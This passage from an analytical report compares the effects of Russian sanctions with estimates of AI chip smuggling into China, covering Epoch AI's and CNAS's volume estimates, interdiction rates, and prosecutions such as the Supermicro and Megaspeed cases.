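The two KSE Institute figures can both be right because Chinese goods are often cheap. Suppose a part costs $1 from China and $3 on average worldwide. If a Chinese seller charges Russia $4, Russia pays 300 per cent more than China's other customers but only 33 per cent more than the world price. Russia paid China a premium before the war too, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities, so the controls did not cause all of the current premium. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on how they treat extreme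 prices and combine different products. The premium over world prices appears to have shrunk in recent months.

Egorov and colleagues found no increase in prices because their measure includes the switch to cheaper suppliers. Before the invasion, goods from sanctioning countries cost Russia 78 per cent more on average than the same type of goods from elsewhere. A factory that used to buy a German part for $178 might now buy a Chinese one that cost $100 before the invasion and costs $178 today. The average price would not have changed, but the factory would probably be getting a worse part.

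Little of the price increase seems to be compensation for lost shipments or the risk of arrest. If losses alone had caused the 122 per cent rise in the price of strategic goods, the formula for a smuggler's break-even price would imply that 55 per cent of shipments never arrived. Emlinger and Lefebvre instead attribute the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to sellers' profit margins. The remaining suppliers could charge more once Western competitors had left. Transport and insurance added only 3 per cent on average, though they rose by 53 per cent for strategic goods from non-sanctioning countries.

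Computer-controlled machine tools show how far such a seller can raise prices. Russia used to buy most of them from the countries that now ban their sale, and it has almost no alternative to Chinese models. The premium Russia paid over China's other customers settled near 300 per cent in 2025. Yet this is the only category of battlefield goods in which Russian imports have grown since the controls began. The higher price brought Chinese exporters more money without reducing the quantity.

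### Quality and delay

Economists infer the quality of Russia's imports from prices and supplier countries, so the evidence is indirect. Egorov and colleagues think Russia has probably accepted worse products in some categories, as do Emlinger and Lefebvre. Chips are a partial exception. Russia had trouble replacing Western integrated circuits with Chinese ones, and Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled Western components in Russian weapons. Russian arms makers therefore seem to still get good chips through middlemen, though fewer than before.

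Most delays were short. Russia had prepared for some disruption. Its monthly imports of integrated circuits and related goods from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million to $63 million in December 2021, two months before the invasion. Supplies then collapsed, and even a partial recovery took most of 2022. Later bans held up individual products for a few months while traders found new routes. Affected companies took longer to adjust, and their revenue was still down at the end of 2023.

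Russia's own officials caused one of the largest recent hold-ups. After President Putin ordered closer checks on goods coming through Kazakhstan, up to 10 per cent of Russia's imports were stuck at the border by November 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). Customs officers had gained wider powers to seize shipments that lacked full paperwork. As this episode shows, an importing country can stop a lot of trade at its own border, but neither Russia nor China wants to do so for the United States.

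### Cheap microchips and AI chips

Russia's weapons makers mostly need cheap chips that many companies make and thousands of distributors sell. Before the invasion, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the battlefield goods that the sanctioning countries exported, so its orders are hard to pick out from lawful sales to Hong Kong, Turkey or the Emirates. AI chips, however, are made by a few firms and sold in expensive servers, and those firms can track large customers much more easily than a maker of simple components can.

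Russia could also turn to China, which supplied 95 per cent of Russia's imports of static converters, a common electrical component, in 2025. China has no such supplier for an equivalent of Nvidia's best chips. Russia's imports of integrated circuits are a closer comparison, because China could not replace the Western products and Hong Kong middlemen filled only part of the gap, at least according to government figures. This gives some reason to expect controls on AI chips to reduce the quantity that gets through more than controls on ordinary electronics did.

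Higher prices also affect data centres more than arms factories. If a missile contains $10,000 worth of imported electronics, a 300 per cent premium adds $30,000 to its cost, which a government at war will readily pay. Chips make up much of the cost of an AI data centre, so even a 50 per cent premium is a large expense, and a private company has to recover it from its customers.

On the other hand, AI chips are valuable enough to pay for a much more elaborate deception, such as a working cloud business. The profit from diverting a box of $10 microcontrollers would not cover the cost of a data centre.

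## How many AI chips reach China and how many are stopped

Every figure for the whole trade in smuggled AI chips is an estimate built from court cases, press investigations and sellers' advertisements, because smugglers file false papers or none. Economists could measure Russia's imports product by product because they had customs records.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, which is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This unit measures computing power, so an older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. At the low end, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total, and at the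 high end more than half. None of these figures includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Researchers can't estimate smuggling just by subtracting lawful sales from production, because the counts aren't accurate enough. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its count of Oracle's chips that had inflated its worldwide total by around 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). That error was larger than the central estimate of all chips smuggled to China.

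### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI averaged two estimates of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. One starts with the cases of chips being diverted from the lawful supply chain that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It then divided by the detection rate to account for undetected smuggling.

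The median detection rate is about 25 per cent and the median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents. This implies that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 remain after the discounts. With that starting point, the total depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for the rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The difference affects the low end of the estimate but hardly changes the middle, because the median is about 25 per cent in both.

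The median draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud, which are loose analogies for chip smuggling. A rate of 25 per cent means that for every chip in a known case, three more reached China unnoticed. Large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones, so the share of smuggled chips detected could be well above 25 per cent, and the total number smuggled lower.

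Smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a smuggler can often trace earlier deliveries. Suppose a broker sends one shipment a month for two years and officers seize the last one. If investigators find the other 23 in the broker's records, the detection rate is 100 per cent but the interdiction rate is about 4 per cent.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of smuggled chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that Chinese companies arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about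 146,000. The full model tends to give a higher total because a few very large sellers pull up the average.

Epoch AI allowed for even larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Over the two years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

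Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion cases. The result is still closer to the higher of the two medians, because both distributions have a long upper tail and one very high draw pulls up the average. Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the errors in the two methods are independent. However, the methods share some evidence, since several brokers whom reporters interviewed appear in both sets of cases.

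### Comparing the estimates year by year

CNAS made the best-known earlier estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used it as the starting point for a 2025 estimate. Epoch AI converted both to its own unit:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
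| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's estimates are 24 to 30 per cent higher than the others in number of chips, but 54 per cent higher in computing power, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI estimates that 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 per cent in the CNAS model. It also estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer B200 generation.

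The three estimates are broadly consistent, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the structure and some of the numbers for its seller estimate from CNAS.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled. Even if customs officers had stopped the same share of crates in both years, three times as much computing power would have got through in 2025 as in 2024.

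CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate of a third is much higher partly because it includes 2025, when smuggling grew and the United States restricted the H20 for several months.

### Whether some chips were counted twice

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's diversion list. The larger, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, concerns $2.5 billion of servers that people at the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly sold to a front company. The other, at about 111,000, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The remaining cases total about 30,000.

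The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap between the company's imports and its inventory. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia listed the hardware at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips are not necessarily in China, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them being there.

Epoch AI treated the front company and Megaspeed as separate because press reports suggested that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres. Prosecutors have since linked the two cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), issued on 8 December, alleges that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new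 Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that a newly charged Chinese executive allegedly paid for some of Megaspeed's servers and used his own companies to hide who they were for. The Associated Press's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle chips.

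A chip would be counted twice only if it was in one of the diverted Supermicro servers and also among Megaspeed's recorded imports. Servers bought through a front company to hide Megaspeed's role would probably not appear in Megaspeed's import records, but some could if the front company sent them to Megaspeed's data centres before they went on to China. The indictment therefore makes double counting more likely but doesn't show that it happened.

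The estimate would broadly hold even if the Supermicro total already included every missing Megaspeed chip. The diversion estimate would fall by about 30 per cent, to roughly 370,000 H100-equivalents. The seller estimate would not change, so the combined figure would probably fall by about 100,000.

If one connected group moved most of the smuggled chips found so far, the trade may depend on a few large suppliers, as Australia's heroin market did. But big schemes may dominate the known cases only because investigators and reporters notice them first.

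### Routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

C4ADS (2026) looked for smuggled chips in trade data instead of court cases. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of nine or ten H100 cards.

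Investigators had traced similar shipments before. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060. On one route, A100s went from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. A Vietnamese company whose website belonged to a Chinese electronics firm then sent batches of eight and 16 to a company in Hong Kong. C4ADS had also found a Vietnamese company importing servers from Taiwan that were listed in trade records as containing restricted chips.

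C4ADS's 50 shipments would together have contained only about 500 H100s, around 0.1 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted a chip only when the records named it, so it would have missed a server declared as tea. The trade data are good evidence of smuggling routes but almost useless for measuring volume.

Some routes start inside the United States, where a buyer can claim that the chips will stay in the country. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards for H100s from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. Its owner told Lenovo's compliance staff the chips were for an American user, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Each board holds up to eight chips, so this order could have contained about as many chips as all the shipments C4ADS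 identified.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (2026) reports that American companies with Chinese owners have also leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. Experts told CBS News that such complex ownership makes it harder to work out how many chips have ended up in China.

### Small sellers and university buyers

Many Chinese sellers offer only a few chips at a time. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and many told its reporters they received dozens of chips a month. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a college student with six A100s.

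CNAS searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who disclosed their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which would imply around 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and a broker may list chips before finding a supplier.

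Some of these sellers may be selling chips smuggled by the large schemes. Gate of the Era sold many Supermicro servers, but Epoch AI could not tell how many came from the front company in the indictment. Other sellers may have their own suppliers, and an American case shows that small smugglers can have one within their own group. One of the four people arrested in November 2025 owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

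Universities have bought restricted chips quite openly. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) identified at least 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders for many kinds of equipment, which makes them hard for US officials to spot. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Many of the sellers were regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

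Costello (2026), writing for the corporate-data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and traced a network of 374 companies. He concluded that US export controls had caused "friction and shortages" without cutting off the Chinese military. That November, Yang (2026) reported that, according to records, Chinese universities on US blacklists had also obtained Nvidia chips.

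Fifty-six chips in six months could not supply a leading AI company. But it is almost impossible to keep a laboratory that needs only four chips from getting them, because one person can carry four in a suitcase. Interdiction has a better chance against companies that need thousands.

### How many chips the authorities stopped

Few public records give the number of chips that officials seized. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that prosecutors are seeking the forfeiture of 50 H200s. BIS also put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company, but Epoch AI gives no quantity. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it doesn't help here.

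Announcements of smuggling cases usually give the value of the entire scheme, including chips delivered long before the announcement. In Operation Gatekeeper, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the owner of Hao Global and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI used a plea deal to count 1,776 H100s from Hao Global that reached China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another case, in which three people allegedly used false certificates to order 750 servers worth about $170 million.

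On deliberately generous assumptions, the authorities stopped at most about 11,400 chips in these cases. At the price Hao Global paid Lenovo, about $22,500 a chip, $160 million would buy 7,100 chips. If the authorities stopped all of those except the 1,776 known to have reached China, they stopped about 5,300. Stopping all 750 servers, each with eight chips, would add 6,000, and the 50 H200s bring the total to about 11,400.

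If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the interdiction rate is 1.7 per cent on Epoch AI's central estimate and just under 4 per cent on its lowest. The real figure for these cases is probably much smaller, because the Justice Department says some of the other Gatekeeper chips also went to China or Hong Kong. Both rates are far below the share of cocaine that police seize worldwide, which is very roughly 40 per cent.

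The hold on Supermicro's shipments is the biggest unknown. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. If only half did and officials stopped the rest, the interdiction rate would rise to about 11 per cent. But according to the indictment, most of the servers went to China, and any that did not may have stayed with the front company.

Supplier refusals are missing from these figures too. A manufacturer that turns away a suspicious customer has no reason to announce it, and the customer may later get the same chips elsewhere. Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved can therefore calculate a reliable interdiction rate for AI chips. The public evidence suggests that seizures alone stop no more than a few per cent of smuggled chips.

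### The flow in 2026

Nobody has yet published a count of smuggling in 2026 comparable to Epoch AI's for earlier years. The Substrate forecasts that smuggled chips will provide about 10 per cent of the computing power China adds during the year. Epoch AI's figure of a third is much higher, but it is a share of all the computing power China owned at the end of 2025 rather than of one year's additions.

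On Epoch AI's figures, China had computing power equivalent to about 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, including 480,000 that smugglers delivered that year. The Substrate forecasts that smuggled chips will make up 10 per cent of what China adds in 2026. For smugglers to deliver another 480,000, China would have to add 4.8 million in total. If it added 2 million, doubling its stock, smugglers would deliver only 200,000. The forecast therefore implies that smuggling will fall sharply unless China's computing power much more than doubles in 2026.

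A fall in smuggling is plausible because the United States began to license some H200 sales in January 2026, which gave Chinese companies less reason to buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI also thought that exposing several large operations might reduce the flow. However, licensed sales stopped in the autumn, and WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found that sellers were still openly advertising restricted chips in November. One Chinese reseller offered to send advanced Nvidia servers from Malaysia to Russia.

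Arrests are a poor guide to how much smuggling is happening now because cases come to light late. In October 2026 the authorities arrested a Californian company owner accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 10,000 to 12,000 H100s, or about 4 per cent of the alleged smuggling Epoch AI had counted. Some of these servers may have left the United States before 2026, in which case they were part of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI was trying to estimate.

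### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted, and joked that nobody could carry Nvidia's newest systems in a backpack. When the Financial Times reported on the smuggling that July, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense.

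Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged the smuggling for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

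An executive at a server manufacturer gave Huang's explanation some support, telling The Economist that properly verifying every end user was "practically impossible". But Nvidia sometimes had unusually good information. It sent staff to inspect the site for the smuggled order of 2,400 H100s because the order was so large, and one of the two numbers behind the Megaspeed gap came from its own inventory.

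In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Five days later, prosecutors unsealed the indictment linking Megaspeed to the Supermicro case.

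## The Supermicro and Megaspeed case

The largest known chip-smuggling scheme allegedly had help from inside Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men. Wally Liaw had co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court.

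### Half a billion dollars in three weeks

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a South-East Asian company, called Company-1 in the charges, to order Supermicro servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, moved them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A freight company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The three men, Company-1's executives and brokers with Chinese customers allegedly used encrypted messages to agree on how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

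Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China. At $400,000 each, the price in the smuggled order that CNAS described, that would be about 1,275 servers weighing 166 tonnes. The United States had just restricted the H20, so Chinese buyers may have been rushing to replace chips they could no longer buy legally.

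### Dummy servers

Supermicro's compliance staff were the first people known to have doubted Company-1. As its orders grew, they held shipments and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought.

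Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, after the real servers had allegedly gone to China. Prosecutors say the group had filled a warehouse with non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. At $400,000 each, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $840 million, a third of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Unless the auditors accounted for the rest at other sites, most of the purchases were missing from the count, even with the copies included.

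The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant from a law firm that represented Company-1. It is unclear whether he fooled them. Scribner reported that when the Attorney General announced further charges on 8 December 2026, he said the investigation had lasted "over a year". It had therefore started before the inspection, so the officials may have known more than Sun realised.

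If Company-1 was in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, BIS had little chance to review the orders in advance, because exporters did not yet need a licence to send advanced chips there. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention any check on Company-1 by Nvidia, whose direct customer was Supermicro.

### An order that suppliers stopped

Suppliers' checks had worked against a less well-connected group. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began looking in May 2023 for servers they could send to China through Thailand. That October, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips, and he certified that they were not going to China.

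English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024, then asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about the compliance review. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale never went through.

The seller was probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. If so, a company that balked at this $170 million order sold almost 15 times as much to Company-1. If the charges are true, the most likely reason is that Company-1 had supporters inside Supermicro, including one of its founders. Compliance staff find it much harder to refuse a customer backed by a founder than a stranger with poor paperwork.

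### One guilty plea and a new defendant

*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His plea supports the allegation that servers were diverted, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

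Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said in March that the company had been deceived, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

The indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 added Shuwei Shao as a defendant. He is accused of paying for some of Megaspeed's servers and hiding who they were for. Shao heads a Chinese electronics company, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Scribner reports that some of the chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao faces up to 30 years in prison on three conspiracy counts. He and Chang are both fugitives, so a jury may hear the Megaspeed allegations only at Liaw's trial, if at all.

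Prosecutors filed the new charges two months after Sun's plea, so his information may have helped them. According to the charges, the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, which suggests that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies. Megaspeed is not a defendant either, and before the new indictment it said that its operations complied with the law.

### The chips missing from Nvidia's count

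Nvidia officially approved Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, within four days of its creation in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed has since acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

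The figure of 86,000 comes from Nvidia's count, which was 50,000 chips lower. Sources disagree about what Nvidia counted. Epoch AI describes an inventory of hardware at Megaspeed's sites, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes a count, given to US officials, of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. If Nvidia was counting sales, it may not have known about the sale of 50,000 chips, and if it was counting hardware, 50,000 chips were missing from Megaspeed's sites.

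Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. In November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found nothing out of place. A month later, Stanciuc reports, it said the missing hardware was in other warehouses, which it had since inspected, but it did not say how many chips there were. Nvidia had also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

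The timing of the counts could also explain part of the gap. At least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips reached Megaspeed in November 2025 alone, according to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites. If the 136,000 includes these chips and Nvidia's count does not, they make up about a third of the difference. That would still leave a gap of more than 32,000 chips, and smuggling to China is an obvious possible explanation.

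The total may also be too low. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, reports that Reuters saw Megaspeed records of Nvidia hardware deals worth $13.3 billion, almost three times the value of the known purchases. Some of the deals may never have led to deliveries. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, but a company's audit of itself is unlikely to settle the matter.

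Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. The 17,544 GB300 chips arrived five months later and were worth about $787 million, more than the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring. They may have come from another supplier. Megaspeed's records include an order for $804 million of GB300 hardware from a company linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The sums are close enough that this could be the same hardware. Nvidia's ban would have had little effect if other companies kept supplying Megaspeed.

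Nvidia's position was also confusing. In November 2025 it said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and had been told no. A year later Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

BIS was slow to act too. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and its officials visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. But BIS didn't add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Foreign companies on this blacklist need a licence to receive American goods. In the 17 months between the visit and the listing, Megaspeed could still import advanced chips through third parties without such a licence.

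### From shipment to arrest

The half-billion-dollar burst of shipments ended in mid-May 2025. Commerce officials inspected Company-1's warehouse about seven months later. Police arrested Liaw and Sun ten months after the shipments ended, and Sun pleaded guilty after almost 17 months. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027, 28 months after the shipments. Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments to Company-1 on hold, but neither the Justice Department's announcement nor NonPro Archive's summary gives the date of the first hold. The earliest dated check is Supermicro's audit in August 2025.

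Measured from the start of each scheme, the delay was usually longer:

| Case | Alleged activity | Route to China | Size | First arrest or plea | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | From May 2023 | Thailand | $170 million order, not completed | March 2026 | 34 |
| Supermicro | 2024–2025 | Taiwan, then South-East Asia | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million diverted | March 2026 | 15–26 |
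| Hao Global | October 2024 – May 2025 | Singapore, Hong Kong | $160 million exported or attempted | October 2025 | 12 |

The range for Supermicro reflects that prosecutors give only a year for the first purchases.

Investigators sometimes delay announcing a case on purpose. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, but the court kept the documents sealed until December. In the meantime, the authorities arrested two more suspects, on 28 November and 3 December, whom an earlier announcement might have warned.

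A long delay between crime and arrest weakens deterrence. A broker who joined the Supermicro scheme in 2024 could expect to be paid within weeks and to face arrest, if at all, a year or more later. The delay would matter less if almost every smuggler were eventually caught, but two of the four men charged in this case are still at large.

### Other prosecutions

Hao Global was part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the authorities announced in December 2025. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The two men arrested later were Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT firm. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan,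 in American warehouses. After federal officers detained some of the hardware, Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

The smallest of the main cases, which prosecutors brought in November 2025, involves Janford Realtor, a Florida company. It collected $3.89 million from China and exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, whose company Earthmade Computer allegedly sent $300 million of servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China.

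Other countries have brought cases too. EconoTimes reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China. Tom's Hardware reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, as Malaysia and Singapore stepped up investigations.

These details lower the estimate of how many chips the authorities have intercepted. The generous figure of 11,400 included 6,000 chips from the Thai order, but the suppliers' doubts seem to have ended that sale. It also included about 5,300 chips from Operation Gatekeeper, where the authorities reported seizing just over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Even if none of that was cash, it would amount to only about 2,200 chips at the price Hao Global paid Lenovo. The 50 H200s from Florida bring the total to roughly 2,300.

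### Whether new smugglers took over

Front companies were easy to replace. In April 2024, two months after the chip maker failed to verify the first Thai customer, English allegedly ordered another 500 servers in a second Thai company's name. By comparison, traders supplying Russia needed about four months to build up new routes after a ban. But English's second order also failed, so the new company name did not get him past the checks.

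If Liaw did what prosecutors allege, he would be hard to replace, because few people can get a server maker to release held shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. His arrest might therefore have disrupted large-scale smuggling more than a cargo seizure would, but nobody has published shipment records that would show whether it did.

The known groups overlapped in time. Hao Global and Company-1 were both buying in early 2025, before any of the arrests in these cases, and Megaspeed was importing chips in the same period. Customers of a network that was broken up may therefore have been able to turn to existing sellers, as in a large drug market.

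There are some signs that the trade continued after the first arrests. WireScreen found that sellers were still advertising restricted chips in November 2026. The servers in the Taiwanese case contained a newer chip than those named in the March indictment, so they probably moved later than the spring 2025 shipments. But EconoTimes gives the date of the Taiwanese charges, not of the shipments, so the servers may have reached China before anyone in the American cases was in custody.

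It is also unclear whether smugglers began sending smaller loads. The largest case in the United States became public in March 2026, after two smaller ones. Prosecutors announced the $170 million Thai case within a week of it, and the $300 million Earthmade case in October. This order probably reflects how long investigations take more than what smugglers were doing. The published values are hard to compare, since Dennis's total of about $974 million for four cases combines diverted servers, attempted exports and bank transfers. Researchers would need the size and date of each shipment to tell whether smugglers were splitting up their loads.

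Smuggling routes have not clearly shifted either. Thailand appears in the scheme that began in 2023 and again in the Florida case, while Malaysia appears in the Florida and Earthmade cases. Smugglers had little reason to leave either country, since exporters needed no licence to send chips there until the November 2026 rule. That rule has been in force for less than a month, too short a time to judge whether smugglers will move elsewhere.

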